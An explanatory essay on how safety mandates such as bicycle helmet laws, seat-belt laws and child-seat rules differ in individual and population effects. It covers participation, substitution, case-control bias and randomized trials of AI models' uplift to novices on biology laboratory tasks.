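# Population effects of safety mandates: participation, substitution and individual outcomes

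## Individual effects, population effects and how they add up

A safety mandate is a legal rule that requires a safeguard, a licence or a test for taking part in an activity or supplying a product. Examples include helmet laws for cyclists, driving tests, prescription rules for medicines and compulsory checks on AI models before release. The usual argument for these rules is that the safeguard protects the person who uses it. A mandate also changes who takes part in the activity, how much of it they do and what people do instead. Those changes can add to the protection, cancel part of it or outweigh it.

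Researchers have argued over this most persistently about bicycle helmets. In *Bicycle helmets and the law*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, Goldacre and Spiegelhalter (2013) distinguished the effect of wearing a helmet on an individual from the effect on a society of requiring or promoting helmets. They were commenting on a study that found Canadian helmet laws had a minimal effect on hospital admissions for cycling head injuries. Yet many case-control studies, which compare cyclists with head injuries to cyclists without them, had found that helmet wearers suffer fewer head injuries.

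Both findings can be right. The case-control studies estimate the individual effect, which is the difference a safeguard makes to one person or one incident when the activity is held fixed. The Canadian study estimates the population effect, which is the difference a mandate makes to total harm among everyone it affects, including harm to people who leave the activity and do something else instead.

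Part of the gap between individual and population effects is arithmetic. Piet de Jong, in *The Health Impact of Mandatory Bicycle Helmet Laws* (2012), cites Australian data in which 35% of cyclists wore helmets before legislation and 84% after it. Suppose a helmet prevents two-thirds of head injuries and the law does not change how much or how people ride. Head injuries would then fall by about 43%, not 67%, because some riders already wore helmets and others still did not.

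The rest of the gap comes from behaviour. Goldacre and Spiegelhalter point out that people who wear a helmet only to avoid a fine may wear it badly, and that some may ride less carefully because they feel protected. They also describe "second round" effects. Some people cycle less and so get less exercise, and if cyclists are safer when there are many of them on the road, those who carry on riding become somewhat less safe.

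None of this shows that helmet laws fail, although Rissel (2012) used much the same distinction in *Wrong-headed laws* to argue that they do. He wrote that helmets can protect the head in some crashes, but that there was very poor evidence that legislation had cut head injuries across the population. Hagel, Macpherson and colleagues (2006) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Arguments against helmet legislation are flawed*. They counted at least six independent studies in which helmets protected the wearer and six studies of helmet laws, all of which found fewer head injuries after the law. So the individual and population effects may well be in the same direction. But nobody can deduce one from the other, and a fall in head injuries after a law does not by itself show that helmets caused it, since a fall in the number of cyclists would also reduce head injuries.

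### The accounting identity

Separating those explanations takes a way of adding up harm that keeps the amount of activity visible. Road-safety research has one. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, wrote the number of people injured as a product of three factors:

Injured = Exposure × (Accidents ÷ Exposure) × (Injured ÷ Accidents)

Exposure is the amount of an activity, such as kilometres travelled. Nilsson called the second factor risk and the third consequence. The denominators cancel, so the equation is true by arithmetic. *Traffic safety*, Connected Automated Driving's European guidance on evaluating automated vehicles, still used these three factors in 2025.

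Nilsson's product describes one group of road users at a time. A mandate can push people from one activity into another, so its total effect needs a sum:

H = Σ Eᵢ × Rᵢ × Cᵢ

Total harm is H = Σ EᵢRᵢCᵢ, where i runs over the regulated activity and each of its substitutes, E is exposure, R is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and C is the average harm per incident. The population effect is H with the mandate minus H without it. The individual effect is the change in R, C or both for a person whose exposure does not change.

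Each channel through which a mandate works changes a particular term.

| Channel | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| The safeguard in a single incident | C if it softens incidents, R if it prevents them |
| Participation effect: the change in exposure to the regulated activity | E of the regulated activity |
| Licensing | E, because some people delay or give up; R, if training or testing makes licence holders safer |
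| Substitution: a move to another activity or product that carries its own risk | E of the substitute |
| Evasion: continuing without meeting the rule | Splits off part of E into an activity of its own, with its own R and C |
| Selection: a change in the mix of participants, because those who leave differ in risk from those who stay | Average R and C of the regulated activity |
| Risk compensation: less careful behaviour by people who feel better protected | R, and sometimes C |

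Nilsson sorted safety measures in a similar way. He put helmets, seat belts and airbags under consequence, driver education under risk, and speed limits under both. This classification is based on a measure's intended effect, so it can leave out other large effects. Helmets belong under consequence, for example, but much of a helmet law's effect may come from changes in exposure. Nilsson recognized this problem and wrote that the effect of safety measures on the amount of traffic is "seldom investigated or presented".

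The identity is always true after the fact, but using it to predict a mandate's effect requires guessing how its terms move together, because they are not independent. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, cites figures for drivers aged 26 to 40. Those who drove about 1,300 kilometres a year had 72.4 accidents per million kilometres, while those who drove about 25,500 kilometres had 5.8. The high-mileage drivers covered about twenty times the distance but had only 1.6 times as many accidents a year (0.148 per driver against 0.092).

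Elvik attributes this to learning, since people who often meet a traffic situation get better at handling it. However, the figures compare different people, who may also use different roads, and Elvik does not claim that they are a stringent test of his theory. They do rule out the forecast that a 20% drop in exposure brings a 20% drop in incidents.

Elvik (2013), in *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist*, defines safety in numbers as accidents rising less than in proportion to traffic volume. Where this effect holds, a mandate that reduces the number of cyclists would leave each remaining cyclist at somewhat higher risk.

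### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, people do 1,000 units of an activity a year, causing 100 units of harm, or 0.10 per unit. A new law requires a safeguard that halves the harm per unit. The law also leads people to give up 200 units of the activity. They replace half of those with a substitute that has twice the original risk, 0.20 per unit, and don't replace the other half.

| | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
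|---|---|---|
| Regulated activity | 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 | 800 × 0.05 = 40 |
| Substitute | 0 | 100 × 0.20 = 20 |
| Total harm | 100 | 60 |

The individual effect of this law is a 50% reduction, while harm in the regulated activity falls by 60% and total harm falls by 40%.

An evaluator who had data only on the regulated activity would report the 60% reduction and might well credit the safeguard with all of it. But the safeguard saves only 40 units of harm, among the people who stay. The other 20 units disappear from the regulated activity because the people who would have suffered them have left. Those who gave up altogether avoid 10 units of harm, while those who switched to another activity now suffer 20 instead of 10. With these numbers the two changes happen to cancel, so the total saving equals the 40 units saved among those who remain.

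The result is worse if the safeguard cuts harm per unit by only 10% and all 200 departing units move to the substitute. The regulated activity then causes 800 × 0.09 = 72 units of harm and the substitute causes 200 × 0.20 = 40. Total harm is 112, which is 12% more than before the law, although everyone who stayed is 10% safer and harm in the regulated activity has fallen by 28%. The break-even diversion is the share of participants leaving at which the harm added by substitution equals the harm prevented in the regulated activity.

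The example assumes that only the safeguard changes the remaining participants' risk. If lower participation raised that risk by 10%, the regulated activity in the first version would cause 44 units of harm instead of 40, and total harm would fall by 36%.

### Harm per incident, per unit of exposure and per head

Much of the confusion in public argument about safety rules comes from people quoting different rates as if they were the same. Harm per incident is C, harm per unit of exposure is R × C, and harm per head of population is H divided by the total number of people, including those who don't take part.

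Suppose the 100 units of harm in the worked example came from 50 incidents in a town of 500 people. After the law takes effect, harm per incident in the regulated activity falls from 2 to 1, and harm per unit of exposure falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Harm per head, including harm from the substitute activity, falls from 0.20 to 0.12. If the population size is fixed, only harm per head tracks the population effect. In the bad version of the example, harm per head rises to 0.224 while the other two measures fall.

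Harm per incident is the easiest of the three to measure, because hospitals and police record injuries and no data on travel are needed. It is also the least informative about total harm. In Nilsson's figures for Sweden in 1999, 5.8% of the pedestrians in police injury records died, compared with 2.4% of the car occupants. But 376 car occupants died that year, compared with 87 pedestrians, largely because Swedes do so much of their travelling by car.

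Per-head figures mislead most for cycling in the Netherlands, where cyclist deaths are far higher per head than in the United Kingdom but less than half as high per kilometre cycled. *Exposure-Adjusted Road Fatality Rates for Cycling and Walking in European Countries* (Castro, Kahlmeier and Gotschi, 2018) reports an average of 125.4 cyclist deaths a year in the Netherlands between 2011 and 2015, and 111.6 in the United Kingdom, which has a much larger population. The Dutch cycled about 15 billion kilometres a year and the British about 5 billion, so the Netherlands had 0.8 deaths per 100 million kilometres and the United Kingdom had 2.1.

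People who follow transport for a living still make this mistake. In the trade publication TransportXtra, one writer used the 2023 death counts, 270 Dutch and 87 British, to calculate that the Netherlands had 12 times as many cyclist deaths per million people. Another replied that this was "gibberish", since far more people cycle, and more often, in the Netherlands.

Dividing deaths by distance does not resolve every comparison either. SWOV's *How does the Dutch number of road deaths for the most important ...*, a fact sheet from the Dutch institute for road-safety research, ranks the Netherlands last on cyclist deaths per inhabitant and sixth of ten countries on deaths per kilometre cycled. Castro and colleagues had given it the lowest rate among the countries with reliable data. The two comparisons cover different years and use different sources for the deaths, which is probably enough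 to change the order of countries with similar rates. Many countries have no good distance figures, so researchers use population or the number of vehicles instead. As SWOV notes elsewhere, this requires an assumption about how much each person or vehicle travels. Such an assumption is wrong for studying a helmet law, because a change in how much people cycle is one of the effects under study.

Whether one activity looks safer than another also depends on the unit of exposure. Nilsson reproduces European figures from 1999 in which car travel killed 0.8 people per 100 million person-kilometres and air travel 0.08, which makes flying look ten times safer. Per 100 million hours, the figures were 30 for cars and 36.5 for aircraft, which makes flying look slightly worse. Both comparisons are valid, but a calculation of substitution has to use the unit that people hold constant when they switch.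 For a traveller who must get to a particular city and will drive if she does not fly, the distance is more or less fixed, so the rate per kilometre applies. For someone choosing how to spend a free afternoon, the rate per hour applies.

### Why a harm count is not a welfare judgement

Even a perfect measurement of H would not show whether a mandate is a good idea, because H leaves out the value of the activities people give up. When people stop an activity, H falls by the same amount whether they valued it highly or not at all. A total ban would therefore look ideal if judged only by the harm in the regulated activity.

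In the worked example, the people who stopped avoided 10 units of harm and lost 100 units of an activity they had chosen to do. If they knew the risk and bore it themselves, their choice is some evidence that the activity was worth more to them than avoiding the harm. If so, the law leaves them worse off even though it improves the statistics. That inference fails when participants misjudge the risk or when the harm falls on other people, as with dangerous driving. H also excludes the money and trouble that the safeguard requires.

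De Jong's model of helmet laws shows what happens when the lost activity goes into the sum. He gives each kilometre of cycling a health benefit, v, from exercise, and an expected injury cost, which a helmet reduces. Among riders who would otherwise go without a helmet, the law makes a proportion p of kilometres disappear. Riders who continue gain the injury cost that their helmets prevent. For each lost kilometre the law is charged with v, less the injury cost that the rider no longer risks. A pure injury count would include that last saving and leave out v. Setting the gain against the loss and simplifying, de Jong finds that the law improves health overall only if

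e × q > μ × β

Here e is the share of head-injury costs that a helmet prevents, and q is the share of all cycling injury costs that come from head injuries. On the other side, μ is p ÷ (1 − p), the odds that a kilometre of cycling is lost, and β is the ratio of net health benefit to injury cost when cycling without a helmet.

The result then depends on β and μ. De Jong takes 0.5 as an optimistic value for e × q, and cites a report for the British Medical Association that put the benefits of cycling at about 20 times the risks. With those two values, the law harms health overall if it removes more than about 2.4% of the affected cycling. At lower values of β, this threshold is higher. If 10% of that cycling disappears, the model gives a clear net loss of health in the Netherlands, where cycling is relatively safe, and either a small gain or a small loss in the United States, depending on which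 of two estimates of β is used.

Supporters of helmet laws dispute the reduction in cycling that μ represents. *Health Effects of Bicycle Helmet Laws* rejects the model, arguing that it falsely assumes that laws reduce cycling, and the review *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reports that any drop in cycling after a law did not necessarily last. If μ is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, and a law is worthwhile under de Jong's model if helmets give any protection. De Jong acknowledges that the model treats all riders as one average rider and leaves out the harm done when former cyclists switch to cars. He also acknowledges that it overstates the loss for people who replace cycling with other exercise, although a lower value of v can allow for that.

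De Jong's sum still covers only health. Some of what it adds could have been included in H from the start. If H counts all deaths instead of crash injuries, an extra hour on the sofa is a substitute activity with its own risk. An evaluator has to choose which harms H counts before comparing mandates. Whatever the choice, H excludes the pleasure of a ride and the time and money it saves.

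## What a safeguard does in a single incident

Researchers measure the individual effect far more often than any other part of the total, but cannot observe it directly. A cyclist who crashes is either wearing a helmet or not, and the same crash cannot be repeated with only the helmet changed. Every estimate therefore compares different people or different crashes, and its reliability depends on how similar they were apart from the safeguard.

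### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts with people who have already been injured (the cases) and compares them with a similar group without the injury (the controls). Researchers check how many people in each group were using the safeguard. If helmets prevent head injuries, helmet use should be less common among the cases than among the controls.

The best-known helmet figure comes from *A case-control study of the effectiveness of bicycle safety helmets* (1989). Thompson, Rivara and Thompson compared 235 cyclists who sought emergency care for head injuries at five hospitals over one year with two control groups. The first was 433 cyclists who came to the same hospitals with other injuries, and the second was 558 members of a large health plan who had had a cycling accident in the previous year. Of the head-injured cyclists, 7% had been wearing helmets, compared with 24% of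 the first control group and 23% of the second.

The odds of wearing a helmet were 7 to 93, or 0.075, among the cases and 24 to 76, or 0.316, among the hospital controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.24, where 1 would mean that helmets made no difference. After adjusting for age, sex, income, education, cycling experience and the severity of the accident, the researchers obtained a ratio of 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.29. Subtracting 0.15 from 1 gives the well-known 85% reduction.

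The controls should show how common helmets were among cyclists who had similar accidents, so a poor choice of controls distorts the result. *Bicycle safety helmets* (1989), a letter in the same journal, objected that 22.6% of the head-injured cyclists had collided with moving cars, compared with 12.5% and 3.9% of the two control groups. If cyclists hit by cars are also less likely to wear helmets, the odds ratio will overstate how much helmets protect, because it will attribute harm from the collisions to the lack of a helmet.

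Thompson, Rivara and Thompson, in *Helmets for preventing head and facial injuries in bicyclists*, later reviewed five case-control studies and found much the same protection in crashes with motor vehicles (69%) as in other crashes (68%), so this objection does not explain the result. The review was not very independent, though, because they had carried out four of the five studies themselves. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* left it out for this reason.

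Olivier and Creighton (2016) pooled 40 international studies of 64,000 injured cyclists. Their odds ratios were 0.49 for head injury of any severity (95% interval 0.42 to 0.57), 0.31 for serious head injury (0.25 to 0.37) and 0.35 for fatal head injury (0.14 to 0.88). The ratio for neck injury was 0.96, close to no effect. Høye (2018) extended the work to 55 studies and found a somewhat weaker effect on serious head injury, with an odds ratio of 0.40. The 85% figure, which describes head injuries of any severity, is therefore at the high end, since the pooled reduction in odds for those injuries is 51%.

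### From an odds ratio to prevented injuries

When Olivier presented the pooled results, his university announced that helmets "reduce the chances of a serious head injury by nearly 70 per cent" (UNSW, 2016). But the pooled figure of 0.31 is an odds ratio, and converting it into a reduction in injuries requires knowing how common the injury is without a helmet.

Suppose 1,000 cyclists crash without helmets and 100 of them suffer serious head injuries. The odds of injury are 100 to 900, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.31, taken as the odds ratio among everyone who crashes, gives 0.0344, and converting back to a risk gives 0.0344 ÷ 1.0344, or 3.3%. With helmets, about 33 of the 1,000 would have had serious head injuries, 67 fewer than without. The table repeats the calculation for a rarer and a more common injury.

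| Injuries per 1,000 crashes without helmets | With helmets | Prevented | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 69% |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 67% |
| 400 | 171 | 229 | 57% |

An odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when injuries are rare, but it makes the safeguard look more effective than it is when they are common. A case-control study alone cannot show which row of the table applies, because the researchers choose how many cases and controls to include.

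Olivier and Radun (2017), in *Bicycle helmet effectiveness is not overstated*, checked whether odds ratios exaggerate the benefit of helmets in practice. For places with separate estimates of how many cyclists wore helmets, they calculated relative risks and compared them with the odds ratios. In Seattle the odds ratio was 0.339 and the relative risk 0.444, so the odds ratio implied a larger benefit. In the Australian state of Victoria the odds ratio was 0.500 and the relative risk 0.353, so it implied a smaller one. These results show no consistent exaggeration, though they come from only two places.

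### People who choose safeguards are different

The more serious difficulty is that helmets are not assigned at random. Helmet wearers may ride on different roads, at different speeds and with different habits, any of which can change what happens in a crash.

Spanish data show how large the distortion can be. Molina-Soberanes, Martínez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Cycling area can be a confounder and effect modifier of the association*, analysed 24,605 cyclists in police records of road crashes. The raw death rate among helmeted cyclists was 1.10 times the rate among the others, but this comparison is misleading because helmeted cyclists were more likely to have crashed at high speed on open roads. Spain requires adults to wear helmets on open roads but not in towns. Police recorded a helmet on 81% of the cyclists who crashed on open roads and 28% of those who crashed in towns, and crashes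 on open roads were more than five times as likely to kill (2.2% against 0.4%).

Adjusting for where the crash happened lowered the ratio from 1.10 to 0.42, which means a 58% lower death rate with a helmet. Adjusting for all the other available variables, including age, weather and type of crash, lowered it only to 0.81, so leaving out location hid most of the effect. Police had not recorded helmet use for more than a quarter of the cyclists, so the exact figures depend partly on statistical estimates of the missing values.

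In Spain this bias made the safeguard look less effective. It often makes a safeguard look more effective, because cautious people tend to take several precautions at once. *Evidence that Seat Belts are as Effective as Child Safety Seats* (Levitt, 2005) uses American data on fatal crashes, in which only 26% of unrestrained children had a driver who was wearing a belt, compared with between 75% and 87% of restrained children. Drivers of unrestrained children also had more past traffic violations and more crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore attribute some of the benefit of a more careful parent to the child's restraint.

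Researchers can adjust only for factors that were recorded, and Molina-Soberanes and colleagues note that, according to Høye, most helmet studies adjusted for age or sex at most. *Weaknesses with a Meta-Analysis Approach to Assessing Cycle Helmets* makes this its main criticism of Olivier and Creighton's pooled estimate. The criticism is fair, since pooling 40 studies narrows the confidence interval but does not remove a bias that the studies share. But for such a bias to explain the estimate, wearers and non-wearers would have to differ enough to produce a 69% fall in the odds of serious head injury while leaving neck injuries almost unchanged.

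### Comparing two people in one car

Seat-belt researchers can account for differences between crashes by studying pairs of people in the same car. Both people are in the same crash, so the outcome for one can indicate how severe it was for the other. *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities* (Evans, 1986) calls this method the double-pair comparison.

Suppose a set of cars each carried a driver and an unbelted front passenger. In the cars with belted drivers, 60 drivers and 100 passengers died, a driver-to-passenger death ratio of 0.60. In the cars with unbelted drivers, 110 drivers and 100 passengers died, a ratio of 1.10. Dividing 0.60 by 1.10 gives 0.55, so belts reduced the drivers' risk of death by 45%. If the unbelted drivers had been in worse crashes, more of their passengers would have died too, so the ratio adjusts for crash severity.

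Evans repeated the comparison with passengers of different ages, in different seats, with and without belts, and obtained 46 essentially independent estimates. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, used people in the front seats as the comparison group for people in the back. It estimated that lap belts cut back-seat deaths by 32% and that belts with a shoulder strap cut them by 44%.

The method needs accurate records of who was belted, and belt laws seem to have made those records less accurate. *Estimating seat belt effectiveness using matched-pair cohort methods*, by Cummings, Wells and Rivara, found that belted occupants in crashes from 1986 to 1998 had 0.39 times the risk of death of unbelted ones. Studies of earlier crashes had found about 0.55. Cummings and colleagues rejected the method of analysis, newer cars and changes in the kind of crash as explanations for the gap. Another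 theory was that some survivors wrongly claimed to have worn a belt once driving without one became an offence.

A few false reports of belt use can greatly inflate the estimated effectiveness of belts. In the example above, suppose that 20 unbelted drivers survived crashes that killed their passengers and told the police that they had been belted. Those 20 passenger deaths would move to the belted group. The ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths would become 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50 for belted drivers and 110 ÷ 80 = 1.375 for unbelted drivers, and the apparent reduction in risk would rise from 45% to 64%. NHTSA later concluded that estimates from crash data since 1986 had overstated the effectiveness of belts, and it compared investigators' judgements of belt use with the cars' electronic records.

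### Crashes that are missing from the data

Levitt's child-seat study also deals with a selection problem. His data came from a register of every American road crash in which at least one person died, so a crash would be missing if a safeguard had prevented the only death in it.

Imagine 20 crashes in which the child is the only person at risk of dying. Ten of the children are unrestrained, and all ten die. The other ten are in child seats, and five of them survive. The register, which records only fatal crashes, will contain ten crashes with unrestrained children and five with children in seats. The seats halved the risk of death, but the death rate in the register is 100% for both groups.

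Levitt's solution, developed earlier with Porter, was to use only two-car crashes in which somebody in the other car died, because these crashes enter the register whether or not the child dies. In his full sample of 37,635 children aged two to six, 29% of the unrestrained children died, compared with 18% of those in child seats and 19% of those in lap and shoulder belts, a reduction of a little over a third. In the selected two-car crashes, restraints cut deaths by 44% to 67%, depending on the type of restraint and the variables included. Levitt acknowledges that these crashes were milder on average for the children, so the result may not hold for all crashes.

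The double-pair comparison mostly avoids this problem because it uses only counts of deaths, and the register contains all of them. This probably explains why Levitt's corrected figures were close to those from earlier double-pair studies.

His main conclusion was that child seats prevented no more deaths than lap and shoulder belts among children aged two and over. NHTSA's count of lives saved by child seats assumed that the children would otherwise have ridden unrestrained. The individual effect of a child seat is large compared with no restraint but roughly zero compared with a seat belt. The comparison with seat belts is the relevant one for a law that makes parents replace belts with child seats.

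Levitt's result does not settle whether child seats prevent nonfatal injuries better than belts do. He cites two studies, based on insurance claims and telephone interviews, in which child seats reduced injuries by about 60% relative to belts, although his own work with Doyle found no such difference for the more serious injuries. The effect of a law also depends on how parents install the seats. NHTSA estimated that parents installed more than 80% of them incorrectly, and one analysis of crash tests put the reduction in deaths at 71% for a properly installed seat and 44% for a badly installed one.

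Neither correction helps with safeguards that prevent incidents instead of making them less severe. If better brakes stop a car in time, no crash register records the event, and comparing the cars that did crash shows only how badly they crashed. In the accounting identity, researchers can use crash data to measure C but not R. To measure R, they need to know how many trips ended without incident.

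### Randomized trials and AI

Random assignment solves the problem of self-selection because it puts careful and careless people in both groups in similar numbers. It also balances differences that nobody recorded. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* rules out such trials for helmets on ethical grounds, and Thompson, Rivara and Thompson's review found none.

Randomized trials are possible when the outcome is performance on a task rather than an injury, and AI researchers have used them this way. Developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Researchers call the improvement a model gives its user "uplift", though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes AI companies and institutes for defining the word in conflicting ways.

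*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had produced them.

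Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. This is weak evidence that models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial had ended. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit is well within that interval. Participants with models got further, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest result was in cell culture. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of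 those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). This P value is above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims.

The trial measures what access to a model does for a novice, but not what a safeguard does, because the researchers used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Testing a safeguard would take a third group who used the same models with the filters on. Real filters block only some answers, but the trial gives a rough idea of the most they could achieve for people like these. If a filter blocked every useful answer and the novices fell back on the internet, their success on a typical task would drop by about 30%, with an interval from a 62% drop to a 35% rise.

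Tests of safeguards usually have no human participants. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of whether models refuse biological requests. It can't show whether the person asking would have succeeded with an answer or failed without one.

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that contrasts the two trials. Newer models cannot explain the gap, because Hong's participants had models from the same families as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation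 in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists for the computer-based tasks. It seems a good deal easier to improve novices' answers to questions than their ability to keep cells alive.

The models in both trials are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes wet-laboratory trials at an early stage and a small study in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. The plans written with Reflection's model scored lower than those written with a competitor, Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Like Levitt's, this comparison is sensible because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the models people already have.

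### From one incident to a mandate

After an accident, investigators often conclude that a particular safeguard would have prevented it. They may be right, but requiring the safeguard can still have a much smaller effect than their conclusion suggests.

Wagenaar cites estimates that wearing a seat belt reduces the chance of dying in a crash by 30% to 50%. When the first eight American states made belts compulsory, however, front-seat deaths per mile driven fell by only 8.7%. The same arithmetic as for helmet laws can reconcile these figures. If a belt reduces risk by 40% and a law raises belt use from 20% to 40%, deaths fall by 8.7%. The fall was larger in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (9.9%) than in states where they needed another reason (6.8%). Enforcement doesn't change how well a belt protects its wearer, so the difference probably came from belt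 use.

An investigator also looks only at people who took part and came to harm. Suppose a review of 100 unhelmeted cyclists who died of head injuries concludes that helmets would have saved 65 of them. Under a helmet law, perhaps 20 of the 100 would have ignored it and 10 would have given up cycling. Helmets would have saved about 45 of the remaining 70. The 10 who gave up would also have avoided dying on their bicycles, though not because of helmets. The review leaves out the far larger number of cyclists who never crashed, who would also be affected by the law.

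The same inference is even weaker for AI. A filter might not have stopped someone who used a model to do something dangerous, because they might have succeeded without the model. In Hong's trial, five people finished the core sequence without one.

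## Participation: what helmet laws did to cycling and to injuries

It is much harder to measure how many people give up cycling because of a helmet law than how many put on a helmet. Hospitals keep records of injured cyclists, but there is no record of the trips people decide not to make. Most of the evidence comes from roadside counts in Australia, surveys and hospital records in the United States, and health surveys in Canada, and the findings are quite different in each country.

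### Counting cyclists in Australia

Australian states made helmets compulsory for adults and children in the early 1990s and enforced the rule. *Head injuries and bicycle helmet laws* (1996), by the statistician D. L. Robinson, reports that helmet wearing in Victoria rose from 31% to 75% of cyclists in the first year. In New South Wales it rose from 31% to 76% among children and from 26% to 85% among adults.

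The helmet-wearing rate can rise because more cyclists put on helmets or because people without helmets stop cycling. Robinson compared the two and found that in Melbourne, the fall in the number of child cyclists was 15 times as large as the rise in the number of children wearing helmets. In New South Wales, it was 2.2 times as large.

Robinson (2006), in *No clear evidence from countries that have enforced the wearing of helmets*, gives the counts behind these ratios. Observers counted cyclists at 64 sites chosen to represent Melbourne's roads, before and after the helmet law. They saw 442 children in helmets before the law. Afterwards they saw 43 more children in helmets but 649 fewer child cyclists, a fall of 42%. These figures imply that the number of child cyclists fell from about 1,550 to 900, so the wearing rate rose from 29% to 54% although the number of helmets hardly changed. The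 number of adult cyclists fell by 29%.

The ratio of 15 is so high partly because the increase in helmeted children was only 43. Another 43 children in helmets among the same total would have halved it. The New South Wales counts are larger and steadier. Observers there saw 1,910 children in helmets before the law. In its first year, they saw 1,019 more children in helmets but 2,215 (36%) fewer child cyclists, a ratio of 2.2. In the second year, they saw 569 more children in helmets than before the law and 2,658 (44%) fewer child cyclists, which raised the ratio to 4.7.

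In Perth, automatic counters on two bridges recorded an average of 16,326 cycle movements a week in the last three months of 1991, before the law. In the same months of the next three years they recorded 13,067, 12,470 and 10,701.

"No strong evidence bicycle helmet legislation deters cycling", a 2016 article by Olivier, Boufous and Grzebieta, questions whether the laws caused these falls. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute, an American helmet-advocacy group, promotes the article in its *Australian debunking of helmet law critiques*. The counts do have weaknesses. The Melbourne comparison has no matching count from a city without a law, so bad weather or some other change that year could account for part of the fall. In Perth, the fall grew from 20% in the first year to 35% in the third, although a helmet law would be expected to put people off at once. Either deterrence builds up slowly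 or something else was also reducing cycling. De Jong points out that cycling per head had fallen in many Western countries since the 1940s, which makes the effect of a law hard to isolate.

Robinson replies that cycling in Australia was growing before the helmet laws. Census figures show that 1.1% of people cycled to work in 1976 and 1.6% in 1986. In 1991 the share rose again in states without enforced laws but fell on average in the others. By 1996, when every state had an enforced law, the national share was 1.2%. Some critics blamed the decline in cycling on a change in the driving age, but Robinson notes that only Victoria had made a change, and only to the age at which teenagers could start supervised lessons. Child cycling fell just as far in New South Wales, where the driving rules had not changed.

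The 1991 comparison between states is the most persuasive part of this reply because it has a control group, though it covers only travel to work. The large drop in child cycling soon after the laws is hard to dismiss, but it is less clear how much of it lasted. De Jong puts Australian estimates of the drop at 20% to 40% and says that its permanence is disputed.

### Head injuries as a share of all injuries

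When people cycle less, they suffer fewer head injuries and broken arms. Robinson therefore looked at head injuries as a percentage of all cyclists' injuries, which should fall if helmets work but stay the same if people only ride less. In the first year of the Australian laws, this percentage fell by an average of only 13%.

De Jong cites a figure of 27.5% for the share of cyclists admitted to hospital in the Netherlands who had head injuries. If the same share of injured cyclists had head injuries before the law, and helmets prevent half of head injuries, an increase in wearing from 31% to 75% would cut that share by about a fifth. If helmets prevent two-thirds, it would fall by about 30%. The observed fall was smaller than either of these rough estimates.

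Robinson doubts that helmets caused even the 13%. In Victoria, the percentage of pedestrians with head injuries followed a very similar trend, even though pedestrians don't wear helmets. A campaign against speeding and drink-driving, which began at almost the same time as the helmet law, cut pedestrian deaths there by 43%. Her best comparison is from New Zealand, where most primary-school children already wore helmets before the law, but helmet wearing among adults rose from 43% to 92%. If the law had worked, head injuries should have fallen faster among adults than among the children, but they did not.

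Hagel and colleagues replied to Robinson in the same issue of the BMJ, citing six studies of helmet laws that had all found fewer head injuries. The studies were a fair objection to anyone who claimed that laws achieved nothing, but Robinson had not denied that head injuries fell. She had attributed the fall to safer roads and less cycling.

Høye (2018), in *Recommend or mandate?*, pooled 21 studies of helmet laws that looked only at cyclists who had crashed, so people who had given up cycling could not affect the result. Head injuries fell by 20% after a law (95% confidence interval 13% to 27%). Serious head injuries fell by 55%, although the interval is wide (8% to 78%). Høye found no sign that studies that ignored general trends in road safety gave systematically different results.

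The 20% is close to what the rough calculation predicts for a helmet that prevents half of head injuries. Høye's estimate is more convincing than Robinson's reading of the trends because Høye used data from more places and tested for the bias that Robinson suspected. Laws therefore probably reduce the harm per crash. The estimate doesn't measure how many people stopped cycling, because the data exclude them by design.

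The Cochrane review *Bicycle helmet legislation for the uptake of helmet use* (2008) included only studies with a control group observed over the same period. Five studies qualified, all of North American laws that applied to children. Head injuries fell in all three studies that measured them, though in one the fall was not statistically significant. None of the five studies reported whether children cycled less.

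### American laws for children

By the end of 2005, 19 American states and the District of Columbia had made helmets compulsory for children. Because they did so at different times, researchers can compare a state that had just passed a law with states that had not.

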